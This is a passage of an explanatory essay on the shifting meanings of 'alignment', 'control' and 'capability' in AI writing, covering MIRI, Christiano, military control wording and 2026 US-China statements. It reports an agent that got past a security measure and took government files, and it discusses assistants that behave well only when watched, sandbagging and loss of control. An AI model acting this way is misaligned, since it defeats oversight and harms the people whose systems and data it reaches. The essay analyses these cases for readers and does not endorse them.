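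On 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* defined a smarter-than-human system as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition covers more than Russell's problem. Besides specifying good goals, researchers would have to make an agent pursue them reliably and cooperate when programmers corrected their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein later added a footnote suggesting that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful, since they didn't want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

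The two texts appeared less than six weeks apart, too close together to show who influenced whom. By one later account from inside MIRI, the institute coordinated with Russell on the word but failed to agree with him on its meaning. Others think Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked it up from Russell's essay. Two researchers had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper that hardly anyone cited. In Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, the linguist Mark Liberman quotes two sociologists, Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who wrote in 1976 about misalignment between what people do and what their culture expects. Liberman thinks this is exactly the sense now used about AI. However, he found no sign that Yudkowsky knew of this earlier use, and two groups can easily arrive at the same metaphor.

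The Arbital page explains why Yudkowsky preferred "alignment" to the alternatives. The word was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, like a rocket. "Control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase, sounded as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and someone had to struggle with it. "AI safety" made the work sound like an optional extra. Yudkowsky argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what makes a bridge good.

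These arguments concern the connotation of "alignment" and don't establish its scope. MIRI's own staff used the word for problems of different scope. Taylor and colleagues (2016) included error tolerance in aligning advanced machine learning systems, so that the systems would avoid large side effects even if their objectives were slightly wrong. In a talk at Google, Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, spoke of aligning AI with "operators' goals", which is much narrower than making the world go well.

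### How "AI control" became "AI alignment"

Christiano's usage changed too, and he recorded the change himself. He had been writing a blog called "AI Control". *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, November 2016) used the three words for increasingly specific problems. Safety was the broadest, and control meant getting an AI to try to do the right thing and not pursue the wrong one. "Value alignment", the narrowest, meant building AI that shares human preferences.

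In 2017 Bensinger started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used these terms. He proposed that they all use "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", and later clarified that he meant only the part that concerns people and their AI systems, not the part that concerns people and the developers they hire. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology, so he went along with the others and renamed the blog. He was still working on the same problem, but in his writing "alignment" now referred to the middle of the three problems instead of the narrowest.

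Christiano didn't always use the term that way, even then. His *AI alignment topics*, a call for funding proposals that Wei Dai dates to 2017, uses "AI alignment" to mean building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". A reader could easily take that for the Arbital definition.

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* introduced the narrow definition on 7 April 2018, after he had a long discussion with Wei Dai and others about what the word covered. It defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The important word is "trying". If A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned, because A was trying to do what H wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. Philosophers call this reading *de dicto*. On the *de re* reading, A would not count as aligned,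 because H does not in fact want the particular thing A was trying to do, which was to buy apples.

An aligned AI in this sense can therefore misunderstand instructions, miss side effects and make moral errors. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano left competence out because he thought many of the problems it raises are less urgent and need different techniques. He also called the definition "extremely imprecise", since nobody knew quite how to apply "trying" or "wants" to a machine. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he named this sense "intent alignment".

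The second step of the procedure asks for cases that separate the senses. These three do it for intent alignment, value alignment with humanity, and the Arbital sense, which some people now call outcome alignment:

| Case | Intent | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant helps its operator embezzle money, as asked | Yes | No | No |
| An AI with good values gives in to a blackmailer, and we later regard this as a serious mistake | Yes | Yes, judged by its goals | No |
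| A hostile AI, deliberately made too limited to do harm, does useful work | No | No | Yes |

People disagree about real cases like these. Christiano put the blackmail case on a list of things he would *not* call alignment problems, and another participant replied that he had thought of everything on the list as an alignment failure. One person at MIRI regards research on keeping a hostile AI too limited to do harm as a fairly central example of alignment research. Someone else found that sad, because "aligned" sounds as though the AI has good intentions.

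Some texts don't clearly use either the broad or the narrow sense. The announcement of a 2017 research prize described AI alignment as ensuring that future AI has goals aligned with humanity's, which sounds like a claim about the AI's goals, but it also invited work on "social, economic or political issues". Wei Dai cited it as a broad use, and Christiano asked whether it was in fact a narrow one. Both readings are reasonable, so it is better to record the text as unclear than to count it for either side.

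### After GPT-3

The word spread quickly in 2018. A weekly Alignment Newsletter began that April, and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, took its name in July. Wikipedia's editors changed a heading from "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. Russell, meanwhile, had largely switched to other phrases, including "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control".

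Most AI researchers still had little use for the idea. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the researcher David Krueger writes that this changed with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could do many things but did not follow instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of other fruits with their French names, end it with "Apple", and let the model continue the pattern. Alignment became a practical problem that was commercially valuable to solve when developers trained models to act as if they wanted to follow instructions, which turned them into products anyone could use.

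Krueger thinks researchers began at this point to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, when it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do what we want. A model can fail to do what we want because it doesn't know how. For Christiano, training that teaches a model to understand an instruction better improves its capability, while training that gets it to follow an instruction it already understood improves its alignment. One round of training may do both, so a developer who reports that a model has become "more aligned" could have improved its capability, its alignment, or both.

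By February 2024, Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, could list six problems that at least some people called "the alignment problem":

- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at solving problems as specified
- ensuring that AI enhances human agency and doesn't erode it
- getting AI agents to learn what people value
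- ensuring that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society

Grietzer argues that calling one of these problems *the* alignment problem causes miscommunication and also assumes a theory of how that problem relates to the others. For example, someone might treat learning human values as the whole problem because they think an AI that has learned them won't take over and will also produce a good society. That theory may be right, but people who use the word this way can hold it without stating it. Grietzer doubts it, partly because an AI could understand human values well without caring about them.

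The broadest uses are among the most recent. In July 2025 a major AI conference, AAAI-26, invited papers for a special track on alignment, and Language Log's *Alignment* reprints the call. The call begins with making the goals and actions of AI systems fit human values, then goes on to security against malicious users, government policy, fair distribution of risks, and public participation. Few papers on the last three topics would count as work on intent alignment.

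Christiano's definition is still in circulation too. Blog posts from July, August and September 2026 link to it, though they may not adopt it. In February 2025, LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place, still had the Arbital definition at the top of its page *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky and colleagues). So the newer senses were added to the older ones without replacing them.

Word counts are a poor guide to this change because they include every sense of "alignment", such as the alignment of gene sequences or wheels. In a rough count of research publications, Liberman found about 1.2 million containing the word from 2010–2014 and 967,000 from 2020–2024. Relative to "results", which he used to adjust for the growth of the literature, "alignment" was most common in 2010–2014, before the AI sense had caught on.

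### Did others corrupt the word?

There are two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, a small community had a clear word for a grave problem, and companies and mainstream researchers took it over for something more ordinary. Yudkowsky has complained that "alignment" now includes too much. A critic who agreed argued in a forum post that the goal of alignment was to keep AI from killing everyone, and that teaching GPT to follow instructions was really work on capability.

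Christiano rejected this history. He answered that "alignment" had never meant that AI doesn't kill everyone, and that Russell and MIRI had both used the word more broadly. He blamed the confusion on "a community being bad at defining and using terms", whose members built contested empirical claims into their definitions. He mainly criticized the Arbital definition, which counts whatever makes advanced AI turn out well as alignment. Under that definition, people working on AI ethics, fair distribution or even raw capability can all say they work on alignment, provided they believe their work helps. He thought anyone who defines a word so broadly can't complain when others stretch its meaning.

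The dated texts mostly support Christiano. The 2014 definitions are about values and beneficial goals, not extinction alone. The critic came to agree with much of this, conceding that "alignment" had probably never referred exclusively to existential risk, but added that people on LessWrong usually meant it that way. That point is fair, because members of a community can share an understanding that none of their definitions states, and newcomers who have only the definitions will miss it.

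The first account is also partly right about which systems the word described. MIRI defined "aligned" only for smarter-than-human systems, which GPT-3 was not, so applying the word to a chatbot extended MIRI's usage. But a company that calls a well-behaved chatbot aligned has a precedent in Russell's usage, which is as old as MIRI's. Russell wrote in 2014 that we would need to solve the value alignment problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems".

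The broad definition also has a defence. The person at MIRI who recalled the switch from "Friendly AI" says that if there were no word for outcome alignment, it would be very important to invent one. Researchers who focus on a neat technical problem may solve it and still get a disaster, because the problem only roughly matched what they cared about. This is a good reason to name the broad goal but a weak reason to give a research specialty the same name, since people then have to settle which research will work before they can agree on who belongs to the field.

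### Inferences that depend on the ambiguity

Krueger worries that the word leads people to conclusions that make the situation look better than it is. Someone who hears that a model is aligned may conclude that its developers have shown this, when it only seems so to them. They may also mistake a tool that behaves as intended for an agent that could be trusted with power, or expect methods that work on today's models to work on superintelligent ones. People also infer that "AI will go well" from "we can solve alignment", without asking whose intentions or values the AI will serve. Krueger notes that AI might be aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people.

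Suppose that a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI assistant handle its purchasing without supervision. Somebody argues:

- In six months of trials, the assistant was aligned.
- An aligned AI can safely do the purchasing on its own.
- Therefore the assistant can safely do the purchasing on its own.

Let aligned1 mean trying to do what the operator wants, and aligned2 mean acting in accordance with the hospital's values. If "aligned" means aligned1 throughout, the trials give the first premise some support, but the second is false. An aligned1 assistant can be wrong about what the hospital wants, as in the case of the apples and oranges, and no one will be checking its orders. If "aligned" means aligned2 throughout, the second premise is more plausible, although the assistant would also have to be competent, but the first lacks support. Staff told the assistant what to buy in the trials,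 so the hospital has learned little about how it would choose between two wards in a shortage. The argument sounds good only if "aligned" means aligned1 in the first premise and aligned2 in the second.

There is also a gap within aligned1, which concerns what the assistant was trying to do, while the trials showed only how it behaved. An assistant that follows instructions only when it expects someone to check would also have passed. So the first premise should say that the assistant *seemed* aligned1. Krueger calls closing this gap the assurance problem and thinks it may be harder than alignment itself, because developers train a model by trial and error and can't easily tell what goals it has learned.

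Soares and Fallenstein made this distinction in the same 2014 MIRI text that defined the word, warning that a system which "merely seems" to meet their challenges is not enough. They illustrate the danger with a 2002 experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit seemed to work on the bench but would have been useless in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing is insufficient without a formal understanding of why a system will behave well. Many engineers would find that standard too strict, but they could reject it and still distinguish "passed our tests" from "is aligned".

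Some definitions include assurance to close the gap. Under the Value Alignment principle of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". By that standard, the hospital couldn't call its assistant aligned based on the trials. But people who learned the word elsewhere won't know the standard is so high.

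The hospital could repair the argument by stating the missing premises: that the assistant really is aligned1, as it seemed to be in these trials, that it is also aligned2 for this job, and that it has enough knowledge of purchasing. The hospital could then test each premise, for instance by presenting the assistant with shortages that its instructions don't cover, or by running trials that give it no sign that anyone is checking.

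Krueger adds that "aligned" is a matter of degree. Current models sometimes misbehave, so it is useful to ask how aligned a model must be for a given purpose, and he says nobody knows. This problem is vagueness rather than ambiguity, so subscripts won't fix it. The hospital would need to decide which kinds of bad orders it can tolerate, and how many.

### Proposals to split or replace the word

The most modest proposal is to keep "alignment" and add an adjective, as in "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment", when the difference matters. The defender of outcome alignment at MIRI has settled for this after giving up on getting everyone to use the word the same way. Christiano uses "intent alignment", and so does Krueger, who argued in February 2023 that people should reserve plain "alignment" for that meaning. Wei Dai wanted to return to the broad meaning instead, or to avoid the word where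 confusion was likely.

The adjective has been more successful than either of these rules, but its meaning has also begun to shift. Krueger's later post explains intent alignment as "the AI behaves as intended". In Christiano's example, an assistant mistakenly brings home apples for someone who wanted oranges. That assistant is intent-aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Krueger's explanation. Writers who use the phrase should still say briefly whether an AI that makes honest mistakes can count as intent-aligned.

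Krueger recommends the name "AI existential safety" for the larger problem of preventing AI from destroying humanity, and for the community working on it. The phrase was in use by 2020. It lets people say that alignment is one way to improve existential safety, which is hard to say if "alignment" names both. Critics worry that people will shorten it to "AI safety", which some take to be about self-driving cars. Wei Dai also points out that "existential" usually covers futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential, so the term is broader than its literal meaning. Krueger thinks the term shouldn't be used to certify particular technical projects, because researchers can't yet say which of them will reduce the risk.

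Some people who were tired of having their terms diluted chose "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name that nobody else would want to borrow. Yudkowsky promoted it. Christiano had little patience for complaints about drift, but he was sympathetic to using the name for work on the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone. The term has not caught on widely, and officials are unlikely to use it in a report. In a March post on the subject, MIRI (2023) referred to "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)", with the old word in brackets to explain the new one.

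Another proposal replaces "alignment" with two new terms. **Aimability** is getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether that is good or bad. **Goalcraft** is working out which goals for AI would lead to the best outcomes. The proposer ran some Twitter polls and found people fairly evenly split over which of the two "alignment" means. The respondents were whoever happened to see the polls, so the results can't show how common each meaning is among researchers or the public. They do suggest that many readers will misunderstand a writer who leaves the word undefined.

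The author is more worried that a problem without a name gets neglected. Researchers can publish progress on aimability, while the question of what to aim at has no field of its own. The author compares treating the two as one subject to putting designers of car engines and designers of navigation systems in the same profession.

The comparison assumes that the two problems are separate, but Grietzer gives a reason to doubt this. Some goals may be easy to instil with one training method and nearly impossible with another, so the choice of method may limit the choice of goals. An engine can take a car to any town, but we don't yet know whether a training method can instil any goal people might choose. If it can't, researchers could still use both words, as long as they didn't assign the two problems to separate teams and expect the results to fit together.

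## What people mean by "control" of AI

People who write about AI use "control" in at least five senses, though the word sounds more concrete than "alignment" because an off switch is easy to picture. That count excludes the sense Christiano gave up when he renamed his blog. The senses differ in who controls what. For example, a soldier may control a weapon, or a government may regulate an industry.

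### From the control problem to AI control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the control problem as a principal-agent problem. In economics, this is the problem a principal, such as a shop owner, has in getting an agent, such as a manager, to serve the owner's interests when the owner can't watch everything. Bostrom's agent is a superintelligence, and the principals are the people who build it. A shop owner can audit the accounts or dismiss the manager, but these remedies work badly on an agent that can outthink the auditor. Bostrom considered two kinds of solution, which were to limit what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and to shape its goals.

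Since late 2023, "AI control" has also named a research programme that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they try to get round the safeguards. The programme doesn't depend on shaping a system's goals, which was half of Bostrom's problem, so a controlled system need not share anyone's aims. A developer who calls a model "controlled" in this sense is describing what it could do despite the safeguards, not whether it is aligned.

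People can have more or less control over an AI system even when it is obedient. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it waits for a safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. With each successive type, the passenger may be better off but has less say over the car.

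### Control over weapons

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase in 2013, and it soon gained support in the United Nations talks in Geneva. The US Defense Department uses a different phrase. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have argued in Geneva that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

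The two phrases can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. Suppose a commander checks that an area contains no civilians, then launches a drone that circles until an enemy radar switches on, then dives at it. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force, but nobody controls which radar the drone hits or, if nobody can recall it, whether it hits one at all.

Both phrases also rely on vague adjectives, "meaningful" and "appropriate". Any government can endorse them, and doing so commits it to little until someone specifies how much control or judgment is enough. According to the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over the use of force, but conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic at present.

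In March 2026 Jiang Bin, the spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, and TRT World quotes him objecting to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) translates the underlying principle as "human primacy", while MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) uses "human-led". A military operation can be human-led without a person approving each shot, so the translation affects how much China seems to promise. The statement also doesn't list the "relevant" weapon systems, so its scope is unclear.

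### Losing control

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An earlier edition instead specified that there is "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Suppose a system has spread to so many data centres that stopping it would mean shutting down much of the internet for a month. This is a loss of control only by the later definition, because there is a clear path to regaining control but taking it would be extremely costly.

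Both definitions use the word "control", so they don't explain what it consists of. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does better by referring to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes AI that people can no longer "reliably oversee and correct". These descriptions also differ slightly, because people may be able to shut down a model whose work they can't follow well enough to oversee.

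These differences affect how we classify real incidents. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data in June 2026 when a security measure blocked it. The agent got around the measure, entered a government institute's data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed in August and later apologised. The company had not reliably directed its agent on that task, so the European wording arguably fits. The Safety Report's definition doesn't, because the company could easily regain control once it knew. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* describes a scheme with three degrees of loss of control: "deviation" is minor and easy to stop, "bounded" is severe but can still be interrupted, and "strict" is severe and persistent. The Australian case looks like a deviation.

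*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* prefers the Safety Report's narrow definition because catastrophes need a different response from other incidents. That is sensible for emergency planners. A regulator looking for early warnings would also want to hear about deviations, but should probably call them something else, or people will stop taking "loss of control" seriously.

People can also lose control without any system disobeying. The Safety Report calls this *passive* loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing the same. In *active* loss of control, the system evades or opposes human oversight. Testing only for the active kind, by checking whether a model tries to escape, would not reveal that the staff in an office approve whatever the model recommends.

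### Control as regulation

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Here "control" means control by governments or international bodies, mainly over companies.

Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports the two statements together. Put without the word "control", Trump rejects international rules for AI developers, and Xi wants people to stay in charge of machines. A hasty reader could conclude that Xi is for control and Trump is against it, but one person could hold both views, for example by expecting companies to keep their own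 systems in check. The remaining question is whether companies will do so without rules that bind their foreign competitors.

The next table has cases that fit one sense of "control" and not another.

| Case | Under control because | Not under control because |
|---|---|---|
| A warship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself, and the crew can switch it off | The crew can stop it | Nobody approves each shot |
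| A superintelligence shares our aims, but nobody could switch it off | Its builders have solved Bostrom's control problem | Nobody can direct it or shut it down |
| A developer can shut down its model, in a country with no AI laws | The developer controls the model | The government does not control the developer |

Superintelligence is the hardest case for a single definition of "control". Bostrom counted giving the machine good motives as a way to solve the control problem, yet a machine with good motives could still operate "outside of anyone's control". People who want AI to be beneficial and people who want it to be stoppable may both say they want it under control, and they would discover that they disagree only if they had to choose between the two.

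### What the US and China said in November 2026

After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published accounts in Chinese and English. In the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen coordination and 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. The English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), translates this as "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The translation is accurate. 始终 means "throughout" or "always", 人类 means "human beings" or "humankind", and 控制 means "control". Xi used the word 应当, "should", so he was saying what the two countries ought to do. Neither account records a promise by Trump.

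Neither version mentions weapons or armed forces, and we can't tell from the noun 人类 which sense Xi intended. It usually refers to people collectively, which might suggest a worry about machines escaping humanity's control, but CCTV News also uses it for the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden on nuclear weapons, where the human would be a head of state or a commander.

Just before the phrase, Xi asked the two countries to guard against 安全风险, which is "safety risks" in Xinhua's English and "security risks" in Thorbecke (2026), *The AI arms race has a new front*. 安全 covers both, but an English reader will probably take "safety risks" to mean malfunctions and "security risks" to mean hackers or hostile states. Thorbecke also notes that a Chinese policy framework released in September explicitly added loss-of-control risks, so Xi may well have meant those at least in part.

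In the Chinese version, Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能 ("super intelligence"), which was by then the US government's name for AI, while Xi talks about 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). A reader who hadn't heard about the new name might think the two men were discussing different technologies.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on CNBC. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI, meaning super intelligence, shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a person involved. Each version covers less than the one before. A drone that chose its own target in the middle of a battle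 would break an agreement about "any military decisions", but it might not break one about launching major operations if a person had launched the operation.

"Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who is told that a strike is under way is involved in it, even if the officer can no longer stop it. Yet the title of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes involvement as being in charge.

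Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the meeting records such an agreement. Perhaps the presidents discussed weapons and the Chinese side left this out, or perhaps Bessent took Xi's general remark to be about weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, by contrast, Xinhua published a numbered list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Thorbecke called Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation", but how low it is depends on what Bessent meant. If he meant that a person must approve every shot, his version would forbid automatic defences that navies have used for decades. If he meant only that someone must answer for the result, most armed forces could say they already comply.

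### Four readings and what would breach them

"AI should stay under human control" has at least three military readings and one general one.

| Reading | What would breach it | What the other side would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: a person approves each strike | The system hits a target that nobody approved | Records of who approved each target, and when |
| Supervision: a person sets the rules and can halt the system | The system breaks its rules, or carries on after an order to stop | The rules, and tests of the stop command, including under jamming |
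| Accountability: a person is answerable afterwards | An unlawful strike for which nobody has to answer | The findings of an inquiry, and what followed |
| General: people can direct AI systems and shut them down | Any model, military or civilian, resists shutdown or spreads beyond its developer's reach | Tests of models, and prompt reports of incidents |

Suppose an air-defence battery fires at anything that approaches a base above a certain speed, while an officer sits beside a stop button. It destroys a friendly aircraft before the officer can react. This breaches the approval reading, because nobody approved that target. It doesn't breach the supervision reading, because the battery followed its rules and would have stopped if the officer had pressed the button, although having two seconds to decide may not count as supervision. It breaches the accountability reading if everyone blames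 the software, but may not if the officer or whoever set the speed threshold faces an inquiry. It doesn't breach the general reading, because the base can still switch the battery off that afternoon.

Human approval can provide very little control, even though it sounds like the strictest of the military readings. CCTV News relays a CNN report that US forces were preparing to intercept and board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer looked into the intelligence report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People were involved throughout, and a person would have approved the boarding if it had gone ahead. Approval gives someone control only if they know what they are approving and have time to refuse. The word "meaningful" was presumably supposed to add these conditions.

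Evidence that an AI system is under control in one sense may be useless for another. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had an outside party assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. A good result would be reassuring about control in the general sense, but an army could still put the same model in a drone that fires without human approval.

### Whether to leave the phrase vague

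Diplomats often choose loose wording on purpose, a practice they call *constructive ambiguity*. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, their joint communiqué said the US "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which can also mean "recognises", so each government could read the sentence as it needed to.

The record on military AI suggests that the United States and China may accept only loose or narrow wording. In September 2024, China did not sign a legally non-binding summit text in Seoul on maintaining "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear weapons (AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)). Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed a shorter statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national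 security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this a "straightforward proposition" and said that neither country had been about to hand the decision to AI (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). In February 2026, both countries refused to sign another declaration on military AI that 35 other countries accepted (RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026)).

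Vague wording becomes a problem when one side wants to check whether the other is keeping its word, because nobody can verify a commitment without knowing what would breach it. In May 2026, a year and a half after the nuclear statement, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging the two governments to have experts work out what the statement would mean in practice.

A misunderstanding could also be dangerous in a crisis. Suppose American planners take "human control" to mean approval, while Chinese commanders practise supervision. If a fault causes a Chinese drone to attack an American ship, the planners may assume that a person ordered it. CNAS argues that talks would help each side tell accidents from intended uses. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in September.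 The channel raises a similar problem, because each side has to decide which incidents to report.

A defender of vague wording can answer that precise wording wouldn't make verification much easier. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person approved a strike, and a software update could let a drone that needed human approval strike without it. This argument is strong for routine inspection but weaker after an incident has come to light, when both governments know roughly what happened and need to agree on whether it was a breach.

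The kind of imprecision diplomats leave in a text also matters. "A person must approve every major strike" is vague because people will disagree about what counts as major, but both sides would know they had promised approval. "Under human control" is ambiguous, so one side may think it has promised approval and the other only accountability. This is less of a problem for the nuclear statement, which has an obvious central case, the order to launch. If two governments can agree on only a little precision, they should specify which sense of "control" they mean and settle thresholds such as "major" later.

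Constructive ambiguity also needs words that both sides have adopted. In November 2026, Xi made a request and Bessent gave a description, in different languages and on different days. Even a vague sentence in a joint text, with the Chinese and English side by side, would have been more useful to officials.

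## What it means to say that a model has a capability

How much control people need over an AI system depends on what the system can do, and developers and governments now run many tests to find out. They usually report the results as capabilities, such as "the model can write working malware". Two careful readers of the same test log can disagree about whether that is true, because one takes "can" to mean that the model has done it at least once, and the other takes it to mean that the model does it nearly every time.

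In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask what it means to say that a model can do something, and what evidence bears on such a claim. The two philosophers draw on their field's long debate about human abilities. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, because she would succeed if she woke up and tried. They propose a similar *conditional analysis* for models. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

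The word "would" means that a model can have a capability nobody has seen it use. "Reliably" excludes flukes, such as a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test. "Tried" is in quotation marks because it isn't clear what it means for a program to try, a difficulty Christiano also met when he defined alignment. In practice, testers can often tell whether a language model is making an attempt. If they ask for a proof and get a refusal or a poem, they learn little about whether the model can prove the theorem.

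This short version doesn't specify how often a model has to succeed to count as "reliably" doing a task, or under what conditions. That is reasonable, since a spam filter and a surgical robot call for different standards, but anyone who reports a capability has to specify both. The choice can matter a lot. For example, GPT-6 Astra's working time was far shorter at the stricter success rate.

Engineers have also used the word differently. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) uses "capability" to mean a fine-grained specification of how a model should behave, which engineers write down and then test the model against. They can therefore list a capability that their model doesn't yet have, which would make no sense on Harding and Sharadin's analysis.

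### Performance, propensity and uplift

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that might help criminals write fraudulent emails. Someone at the company who says that the model "has the capability" could mean any of these:

| Claim | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The model scored 80% on a set of email-writing tasks | The test results |
| Capability | It would reliably write convincing fraudulent emails if it tried | Tests designed to get its best work |
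| Propensity | It tends to write such emails when people ask | Tests with the kind of request that users make |
| Uplift | Criminals trick more people with the model than without it | A comparison of people who have the model with people who don't |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its propensity to help with them but may leave its capability intact. The developer can rely on the refusals only until somebody finds a wording that gets around them. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the refusals offer little protection, because other people can retrain the model to comply.

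Capability doesn't guarantee uplift. Criminals who already have good scam templates gain little from a model that writes more of them. But a model that couldn't run a fraud by itself might still help criminals by correcting the grammar in their emails.

In their safety policies, developers often use "capability" to mean uplift, or how much a model helps people do something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes policies in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether a model has that ability depends partly on who those people are and what they could do without the model. The Forum therefore describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of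 the core steps, with and without the model. Checking only the model's answers to exam questions would not measure how much it helps them.

A single test can also stop measuring gains in capability as scores approach the highest achievable level. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, and two later models scored 88.7% and 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. The small gains after GPT-4 therefore don't show that models had almost stopped improving.

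### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools or training. Using a list of fruits to get French translations from GPT-3 was a simple case. The software around a model can matter as much, as it did for Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

If a model succeeds at a task without having seen the answer, that is good evidence that it has the capability. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because a model can fail for other reasons. It may have refused, misread the format of the question or lacked a tool that users will have. It may also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Such failures don't show whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried in suitable conditions, which is the test under the conditional analysis.

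To make a failed test better evidence that a model lacks a capability, testers can train the model not to refuse, give it the tools it needs and give specialists time to work on the prompts. They can also check that the same set-up brings out abilities they already know the model has. If it doesn't, the set-up may be at fault.

If a model succeeds after testers train it on thousands of worked examples, they may have taught it a new ability instead of eliciting one it already had. That result could be misleading for a model that people can use only through an app, but it is still relevant for a model with published weights, because a determined group could do the same training. Saying who could get the model to succeed, and with how much work, is clearer than arguing about whether it had the ability before the training.

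### Two successes in a hundred attempts

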